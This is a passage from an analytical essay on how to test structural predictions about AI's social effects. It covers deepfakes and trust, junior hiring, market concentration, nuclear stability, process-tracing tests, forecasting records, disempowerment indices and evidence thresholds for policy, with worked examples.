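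The remaining explanation is that the harm is a gradual loss of trust. Politicians can dismiss real footage as fake, which is known as the liar's dividend. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise this danger but leave it out of their analysis. Counting fakes would capture almost none of this harm. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that one political video in a thousand is fake, and that viewers respond by disbelieving 5% of the genuine ones. They would wrongly reject about 50 real videos for every fake in circulation.

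The table shows what each explanation would lead us to expect.

| What researchers could measure | The warning was wrong | Countermeasures worked | Trust is slowly falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters misled by fakes where countermeasures are weak | Few | More than elsewhere | Could be few |
| Belief in genuine videos | Steady | Steady where countermeasures are strong | Falls most where people see most fakes |
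| Politicians who successfully dismiss real footage | No increase | Increase only where countermeasures are weak | Increase over several elections |

Disclosure laws vary across US states, so researchers can compare states. They would have to check that campaigns obeyed the laws and that the states did not already differ in other ways. To measure trust, they would need to survey the same people over several elections and test whether respondents believe genuine videos, not only whether they spot fakes. They would also need a baseline, because political polarisation was already making people trust the media less.

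Even if trust clearly fell, the warnings themselves might have caused the fall. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* raises the possibility that alarmist talk about AI and elections could reduce trust and satisfaction with democracy. Six weeks before the 2024 US election, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned about misleading AI content, probably far more than had seen a deceptive deepfake. An experiment could help by randomly assigning people to see fakes, warnings, both or neither, and then asking them all to judge genuine footage. If the warnings reduced trust as much as the fakes did, the prediction would be partly self-fulfilling.

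### When employers believe the forecast

A forecast of job losses could also appear correct because people acted on it. Suppose managers read that AI will soon do the work of junior analysts, and stop recruiting them before buying any AI. Employment would fall in occupations with high exposure scores, even if the technology later proved unable to do the work. Managers' explanations would not settle why employment fell, because their statements about AI are unreliable.

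Merton's essay suggests a better test. White trade unionists in the United States had excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Merton argued that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking by leaving many Black workers with few other jobs. His evidence was that strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions admitted Black workers.

Similarly, if firms stopped hiring juniors only because of a false forecast, those that kept hiring should do at least as well as their rivals, and those that stopped should have to resume as work piles up. If AI does the juniors' work, firms that stopped should produce as much as before with fewer people. In both cases, young people miss out on jobs they might have got in a world without AI, but only the second case would confirm a prediction that AI can replace them.

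### A test for claims of prevention

Quiggin noticed that officials who recommended Y2K repairs ran little risk of embarrassment, because they could always credit the repairs if nothing happened. The same excuse is available to anyone who predicts harm from AI. "It was prevented" should therefore rescue a prediction only if its defender can do three things:

1. Name the measure that prevented the harm.
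2. Show that people actually applied it.
3. Show that results were worse where they did not.

A signed treaty or a law is not enough to meet the second condition. Chemistry World's *New production breaking the Montreal Protocol demands a concerted response* describes new CFC production that broke the rules, so scientists have to measure CFCs in the atmosphere as well as check which countries have signed.

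The third condition, a comparison with what happens when less is done, is usually the hardest to meet. CFCs spread around the whole planet, so no country could serve as a comparison, and researchers had to use a well-tested simulation instead. The Y2K repairs meet the first two conditions, but the countries that did least did not have clearly worse results, and the help they received from others makes that comparison hard to interpret. The claim that countermeasures protected the 2024 elections meets the first condition and, in a few famous cases, the second. Until someone finds more harm where countermeasures were weaker, the quiet elections should count against the warning that fakes would swing them.

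If a prediction fails the test, prevention may still have played a part, but the prediction can't be credited with it. Sceptics who dismiss a harm as a self-fulfilling prophecy need similar evidence. They should identify the belief and show that people acted on it before the technology could have caused the harm, and that the harm was smaller where people didn't believe the forecast.

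## What evidence would count for or against a structural prediction?

Political scientists often have to explain a single war or revolution that they cannot rerun or compare with many others. One method they use is process tracing, which means examining evidence from inside a case to see how one event led to the next. It suits structural predictions because each link in a chain from AI to harm should leave traces, such as a memo, a budget or a change in hiring, long before anyone can observe the harm.

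### Four kinds of test

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests that go back to Stephen Van Evera's work in the 1990s. They could be used, for example, to assess the claim that AI led a particular company to stop hiring junior analysts.

A claim must pass a hoop test to stay credible, but passing proves little. If AI caused the company's decision, its managers must have had AI tools or expected to get them. The claim is very doubtful if they had no tools and expected none. Having the tools supports the claim only weakly, because many companies that kept hiring had them too.

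A memo that cancels the analysts' recruitment because a model now writes their reports would be a smoking gun, meaning strong evidence for the claim. Failing to find one would hardly count against the claim, because few managers write such memos.

Weak evidence, such as a chief executive telling investors that AI is making the company leaner, should change our confidence in a structural prediction only slightly.

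A doubly decisive test gives strong evidence whichever way it comes out. Suppose the company drew lots to decide which offices got AI tools first. We could be fairly sure that AI was the cause if hiring then fell only in those offices, and fairly sure that it wasn't if hiring stayed the same in both groups.

Andrew Bennett gives a numerical example of a smoking-gun test in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* (2014). He starts with 40% confidence in a claim and supposes that researchers have a 20% chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true and 5% if it is false. The table adds invented numbers for the other three tests, also starting from 40%.

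| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | If found | If not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 50% | Ratio 1.2, confidence 44% | Ratio 0.8, confidence 35% |
| Hoop | 95% | 80% | Ratio 1.2, confidence 44% | Ratio 0.25, confidence 14% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 5% | Ratio 4, confidence 73% | Ratio 0.84, confidence 36% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | Ratio 19, confidence 93% | Ratio 0.05, confidence 3% |

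Dafoe's standards for choosing what to forecast in effect call for doubly decisive tests, which would support a prediction strongly if passed and count strongly against it if failed. Such tests are rare, but weaker ones can add up if they are independent. Five independent tests, each favoring the prediction with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would together raise confidence from 40% to 84%. Five exposure measures applied to the same payroll records would not raise it that much, because a flaw in the records would affect all of them.

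Bennett also uses the arithmetic to catch overconfidence. Someone whose confidence in a claim jumps from 40% to 95% has treated the evidence as about 28 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and should be able to say why. He adds that evidence can fit a claim and still count against it. AI could have caused adverts for junior and senior jobs to fall together, but a general hiring slump is more likely to produce that pattern, so seeing it should lower our confidence that AI is the cause.

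The calculation treats a claim as either true or false, but AI and interest rates may both have reduced hiring, so it is better to test a claim about size, such as "AI caused at least half of the shortfall". The evidence may also be unreliable. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, warns that hoop tests and smoking guns become straws in the wind when there is enough doubt about them. If another 10% of companies wrote memos crediting AI just to impress investors, whatever the real reason for their cuts, the chances in the smoking-gun row would rise to 30% and 15%, and the ratio would fall from 4 to 2.

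### One broken link is enough

If each of three arrows has a 70% chance of holding, the whole chain has a 34% chance, as in the earlier example. Proving the first arrow would raise that only to 49%. But evidence that cut the first arrow to 5% would lower the chain's chance to about 2.5%, even with the other two still at 70%. A mechanism is therefore easier to refute than to confirm, and researchers can refute one without observing the harm.

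Evidence that no government fears for its submarines would refute only one mechanism by which AI could contribute to a nuclear war. AI could still contribute by producing false alarms. A defender who then points to false alarms is making a new prediction and should find new evidence for it. A causal link that fails with today's AI may also hold once AI improves, so researchers should say which systems their results cover.

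The table lists some of the most useful observations for three of the 2019 claims.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it | Main rival explanation | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes nuclear forces insecure | Officials raise alert levels and give AI-aided tracking as the reason | Archives show that officials knew about the tracking and did not fear it | A rival's new missiles or defences | Archives, interviews, budgets, satellite images |
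| AI concentrates markets | Big firms gain share fastest in the industries that use AI most | Small firms gain as much from AI as big ones | Mergers and cheap credit | Census and tax records, merger filings |
| AI displaces workers | Hiring falls in the offices that get AI first, while output holds up | Firms that adopt AI hire as many juniors as similar firms that don't | Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom | Payroll records, job adverts, staged roll-outs |

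### Do governments fear for their weapons?

In the first link of the nuclear chain, better tracking causes fear. Any frightened government would spend money on hiding its weapons, for example with decoys or quieter submarines. But navies do this anyway, so this hoop test is easy to pass. A better test is whether spending on concealment rises fastest for the weapons that AI makes easier to find.

The strongest evidence for the claim would be an official paper recommending a higher alert level because AI might locate the country's submarines. Secrecy makes such a paper very hard to find. Suppose that researchers have a 5% chance of seeing one today if the claim is true and a 0.5% chance if it is false, perhaps because some officials exaggerate threats to get bigger budgets. Finding one would have a likelihood ratio of 10, but finding nothing would have a ratio of about 0.95 (0.95/0.995), which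 is almost no evidence against the claim. If opening the archives raised the 5% chance to 60%, finding nothing would have a ratio of about 0.4, and the search would be a serious test of the claim.

Collier describes a study in which Nina Tannenwald used official documents, memoirs and biographies to argue that horror at the use of nuclear weapons in 1945 grew into a taboo that later restrained American leaders. She needed evidence that the horror was real and widespread and that it amounted to a taboo. She also had to weigh other explanations for why the United States did not use the weapons again. A study of AI and nuclear fear would need the same steps, and would have to establish that officials were afraid before asking what the fear made them do.

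The second link, from fear to early escalation, is easier to test, but the tests are less realistic. Researchers could run the same simulated crisis with many teams of former officials and tell half of them, chosen at random, that an AI system has probably located their submarines. If those teams escalated no sooner than the others, that would count against the link. But either result would be weak evidence, because the players would not be risking real cities.

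If opened archives showed that well-informed leaders in several crises never worried about AI-aided tracking, this route to war would be close to refuted for that period. Researchers could reach that conclusion without observing a war or counting years of peace.

### A test for the jobs dispute in 2027

The first step in the argument about labour is now hard to doubt, because AI can do many kinds of office work that machines could not do in 2019. The dispute is about whether this makes firms hire fewer people.

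The Danish finding that workplaces using AI did not account for the fall in young people's employment comes close to a failed hoop test for the prediction in Denmark. The American study of firms that advertised for AI specialists supports the prediction. Neither result settles the question, because firms that adopt AI early may already differ from other firms.

If a company introduces AI in stages and chooses at random which offices go first, researchers can compare hiring in the two groups before the remaining offices adopt it. The comparison would come close to confirming or refuting a prediction about hiring at that company. It would not show the effect on national employment, because one company's use of AI can also affect hiring at others.

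An easier test needs only payroll data that are already being collected. If hiring fell once and stayed low, the employment gap between exposed and unexposed young workers should level off around the end of 2026. Suppose the gap has a 60% chance of still widening in late 2027 if AI is steadily replacing beginners, and a 20% chance if interest rates caused a single lasting cut in hiring. The likelihood ratio for steady replacement over a single cut would then be 3 if the gap were still widening and 0.5 if it had levelled off.

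A recession before then would spoil the test. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that adverts for the occupations most exposed to AI also fell more sharply than others in early 2020, when language models could not have been the cause. These occupations seem to suffer more in any slump, so in a recession the second chance would be much higher than 20%. Both sides should agree now on how they would adjust for a recession, perhaps using the size of the 2020 fall as a guide.

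Iscenko and Curto Millet also recommend tracking wages and job adverts alongside employment. If AI reduces demand for beginners, their pay should eventually fall too, unless employers are reluctant to cut it. If beginners become scarce because fewer young people want the work, their pay should rise.

### Has competition between AI companies fallen?

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share:

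HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal-sized firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the index for language model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, which is equivalent to going from 2.2 equal-sized firms to 4.8. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while the Chinese company DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% within 18 months.

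Whether a score of 2,086 is high depends on the official standard used. The paper calls the market "moderately concentrated", which was correct under the 2010 US merger guidelines. But *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) explains that regulators lowered the threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800 in December 2023. Although the market for language models has become much less concentrated, it is still highly concentrated by the current standard.

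Other measures suggest a less competitive market. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that businesses were spending $37 billion on models by the end of 2025, with 40% going to Anthropic, 27% to OpenAI and 21% to Google. Adding the squares of only those three shares, a cautious method that *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses for AI supply chains, gives a minimum concentration score of 2,770. The companies that share the remaining 12% could add at most 144.

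The unit of measurement also affects how concentrated a market appears. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) studied OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Concentration among model makers there rose by 72% when measured in dollars rather than tokens (the chunks of text that models process). *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts business relationships and notes that weighting firms by revenue would probably show more concentration. Anthropic and OpenAI take 89% of AI startup revenue, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, but that figure excludes Google.

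Concentration also differs between the layers of the industry. *Competition in GenAI Updated Assessment*, in which the European think tank cep revisited its own forecast two years later, found that models had become notably more competitive than cep had expected, while Nvidia's dominance in computing had increased. In cloud infrastructure, Amazon had 28% of spending in early 2026, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in New Space Economy. Those shares put the market's concentration score at 1,421 or higher, which is not enough to tell whether it is above the current threshold.

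Some early fears that one company would dominate the AI market now look mistaken. Korinek and Vipra (2024) recall that in September 2023 they described GPT-4 as having a large technological lead and OpenAI as having most of the market. A year later, they called the same market very dynamic and in flux. A 2023 prediction that OpenAI would keep its lead permanently would have been wrong.

But these figures are weak evidence about the 2019 claim. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were concerned that larger firms in industries generally might get more out of AI than smaller ones. The figures cover only companies that sell language models, so they don't show whether, for example, big insurers are squeezing out small ones. There is also no baseline, because without AI there would be no market for language models. And a market that starts with one dominant pioneer can hardly become more concentrated. If such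 a market has a 60% chance of opening up when AI favours big firms, and an 80% chance when it doesn't, the fall since 2023 has a likelihood ratio of 0.75, which is only weak evidence against the claim.

Competition between model makers is relevant to the first link in the chain. If it keeps good models cheap, small firms can afford the same tools as large ones, and firm size should matter less. To test this, researchers would need to compare how much productivity rises at large and small firms after they adopt AI. Comparing how often they use AI would not be enough, because large firms may have bought it sooner.

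### Rewriting the monopoly prediction

The 2019 remark about monopoly is that markets could become less competitive if larger firms get more out of AI. The table restates this as a prediction that evidence could refute, though other numbers would also be reasonable.

| Element | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Population | US industries, excluding those that make AI chips, run clouds or sell models |
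| Measure | The four largest firms' share of sales in each industry |
| Comparison | The third of industries that used AI most in 2026 against the third that used it least |
| Baseline | The difference between the two groups' trends from 2012 to 2022 |
| Size | A rise at least three percentage points larger in the heavy users, beyond that baseline |
| Date | From 2022 to 2032 |
| Falsification condition | The extra rise is smaller than three points |

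The Census Bureau collects detailed sales figures for years ending in 2 and 7, so the 2032 data should show whether the prediction succeeded. Suppose the extra rise has an 80% chance of reaching three points if AI favours big firms as much as the prediction implies, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The first chance is below 100% because mergers and chance events could hide a real effect. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that AI favours big firms that much should raise it to 89% if the prediction succeeds and lower it to 18% if it fails.

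The new version leaves out the AI companies themselves, although many people worry more about their power than about the power of insurers or supermarkets. It would not detect pressure that AI put on every industry equally. It also treats the country as one market, so it would show a loss of competition if a few national chains grew, even if each town ended up with more shops.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also never predicted an extra rise of three points. If the extra rise were one point, the testable version would be false but their remark could still be true. So it is much better for people who believe a prediction to write the testable version themselves.

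Making a question scoreable can also change its meaning. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It wanted to know how likely rapid AI progress was by 2030, but people in 2030 might disagree about whether progress had been rapid. It therefore asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description. The report then presented the average predicted share, 23%, as the chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

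*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, distinguishes between asking how likely an outcome is and asking what share of a panel will later say it happened. Suppose someone thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to do so if it doesn't. Their best answer to the survey question, which asks about the panel, is about 36% (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2), well above the chance they give to rapid progress. At least one panellist later admitted misreading the question, so nobody can be sure what the survey's 23% figure measures. The institute corrected the report but defended scoreable questions, arguing that researchers need them to find out who forecasts well. Titotal suggests asking both the direct question and a scoreable one. The same approach would work for structural predictions. An author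 could publish a vague belief alongside a testable version, and say how much the result of the test should affect confidence in the belief.

### Who is keeping score?

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The organisers hoped to learn whether people who forecast the near future well also held particular views about long-term risks.

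So far, forecasters' accuracy has favoured neither those more worried about long-term risks nor those less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have known answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these, and the correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimate of each long-term risk was close to zero.

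The forecasters did differ on AI. Superforecasters gave the actual results on four tests of AI ability an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. But both groups were too optimistic about green technology, including the cost of hydrogen made with renewable power.

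Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Forecasts of AI's effects should have to beat the same formulas. If concentration was already rising by half a point a year, a forecast that it will keep rising at that rate deserves no credit as a prediction about AI.

More recent results suggest that AI capabilities are advancing faster than forecast, but that large social effects are not arriving early. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems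 in September 2026. Yet most forecasters, including Todd, had correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Capability forecasts did a little better in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, where median forecasts were close on four tests and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth.

For structural claims, this is good evidence for the first link in the causal chain but little evidence about the later links, because someone who believes the prediction can still argue that the later effects haven't had time to appear.

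LEAP follows the same people over time, so it can show who changes their mind. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved. But the scale measures importance rather than harm, so a technology could reach 9 by doing a great deal of good. To test a structural prediction, the panel would have to forecast particular harms, with a comparison group.

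Ordinary forecasting contests have difficulty with questions about causes because a prediction market can pay out only on events people can observe (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). A market could settle whether concentration rises in countries that adopt AI quickly, but not whether AI caused the rise. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are trying to get around this with the strategy game *Freeciv*. They can reload a saved game, change one thing, play it again and compare the counterfactual outcome with a forecast. Failure to forecast causes in *Freeciv* is a reason to trust a forecaster less, though success there may not carry over to the real world.

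The same article reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. The sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. Parity does not refute that prediction, but it should make them less confident in it.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard and Revelio Labs' tracker come closest to a running check on predictions about jobs. Frequent updates help in spotting a turning point, such as the levelling off that could come around the end of 2026, but it is easy to read too much into them. Most people in the payroll data keep the same job from one month to the next, so 12 monthly updates contain far less information than 12 separate studies would.

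### Could an index track disempowerment?

Several people have proposed ways to measure gradual disempowerment since Kulveit and colleagues published their paper on it. David Duvenaud, a co-author, described a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. The website *Tracking AI Influence* already collects indicators of AI's role in work, culture and public life.

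Deciding what to measure is the hard part. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposals rely on how much people use AI, which does not distinguish uses that give people more control from uses that take it away. For example, a programmer who lets AI write all the code may still be getting exactly the program they wanted. The post suggests better signs, including whether people can predict what a system will do and whether they approve its decisions without really checking them.

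The designers of an index also have to decide how much weight to give each part. Suppose labour's share of income falls by 10%, while the share of government decisions that officials can explain rises by 10%. The index would stay the same if the two had equal weight, but would show a clear loss of human influence if income had three-quarters of the weight. Both choices are defensible, so the designers should fix the weights before they see the data and publish each part separately.

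### When people game the indicator

Once an indicator affects money or reputations, people have a reason to improve the number without improving what it stands for. Raymond Douglas, who wrote the disempowerment paper with Kulveit and colleagues, lists this problem, known as Goodhart's law, among those that designers of an index would have to solve. He adds that governments might themselves have an incentive to reduce human influence, which makes it awkward to put them in charge of the figures.

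Suppose an index measures the share of welfare decisions that a human approves. A ministry could score 100% by having one official click "approve" on thousands of AI recommendations a day, even though human control would have almost disappeared.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* includes a good defence, which is to slip in some cases that the official ought to reject. Approvals are evidence of real checking if the official catches 90 of 100 planted errors, but not if the official catches only five. A commenter on the post notes that this would still miss some failures, since an official might spot an error and let it through for fear of being blamed for the delay.

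The other indicators can also be gamed. A company worried about regulators can argue for a wider definition of its market, which lowers its share. An employer that wants to look friendly to graduates can advertise junior posts it does not intend to fill. People who warn about AI have incentives too, since an organisation that raises money to fight a danger can choose whichever indicator is getting worse. It would help to track several indicators that are hard to fake together, such as job adverts and salaries paid, because paying people it has not hired would cost a company far more than posting false adverts.

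### How much evidence is enough?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that requiring very strong evidence before acting leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point to debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when calls for more evidence helped industries delay regulation. They think AI policy should first aim to produce the missing evidence, for example by making companies disclose more.

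A list of past warnings that includes only those that turned out to be right is one-sided, and adding the worst forecasts about the millennium bug would make it less so. But a government that demands proof before it requires any disclosure may never get the proof, because much of the evidence about AI's effects is in companies' private records.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have neither a set of similar past events from which to estimate the chance of extinction nor a tested theory from which to derive it, so their estimates are personal judgements expressed as numbers. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* similarly notes that researchers' estimates range from 0% to 99%, and argues that a probability is useful only if events can show it to be wrong. It recommends that governments set thresholds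 for observable harm and begin with the cheapest reversible steps.

Part of this disagreement disappears once we separate believing a claim from acting on it. Let p be the chance that a structural claim is true, B the harm that a policy would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the policy, which society pays either way. On average, the policy is worth its cost if:

p × B > C, or p > C/B

Suppose a policy costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if a structural prediction is true. The policy is worth adopting if the prediction has more than a 5% chance of being true, so someone who gives it a 10% chance should support the policy even though they think the prediction is probably false. If the policy cost $15 billion, the threshold would be 75%, and someone who was 60% confident in the prediction should oppose the policy despite thinking the prediction is probably true. How much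 evidence is enough therefore depends on the decision it will inform.

The same arithmetic shows what better evidence is worth. Suppose the policy costs $8 billion, so the threshold is 40%. If the government is only 30% confident, it should not act yet. Now suppose a study would detect a real effect 90% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time. If the government acted only on a positive result, it would gain about $3 billion on average (0.3 × 0.9 × $20 billion in harm prevented, minus 0.305 × $8 billion in costs). It should be willing to pay up to that amount for the study, if the result came in time. This supports Casper and his co-authors' main recommendation, and someone who doubts the harm can accept it too.

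Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the calculation is only as reliable as p. That matters less when the threshold is outside the range of people's estimates. If reasonable people put a claim anywhere between 10% and 60%, they should all support a policy with a 5% threshold and all oppose one with a 75% threshold. The objection is strongest when the threshold falls between the estimates. It is also strong when the possible harm is as large as extinction, because C/B is then so close to zero that almost any guess would justify almost any cost.

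A government that declines to spend $1 billion to prevent $20 billion of harm is acting as if the chance of that harm were below 5%, even if it refuses to estimate that chance.

Cosmos Institute's approach works well for jobs and markets, where the harm would be visible and governments could at least partly reverse it. Governments can collect better data now, prepare help for displaced workers and spend more if the indicators pass a level they chose in advance. The approach works badly for nuclear war, where governments might have no chance to respond after the first observable harm. They would have to base their thresholds on an earlier step toward war. For instance, two rivals might agree to open talks on alert levels as soon as sea trials showed that AI could reliably find hidden submarines.
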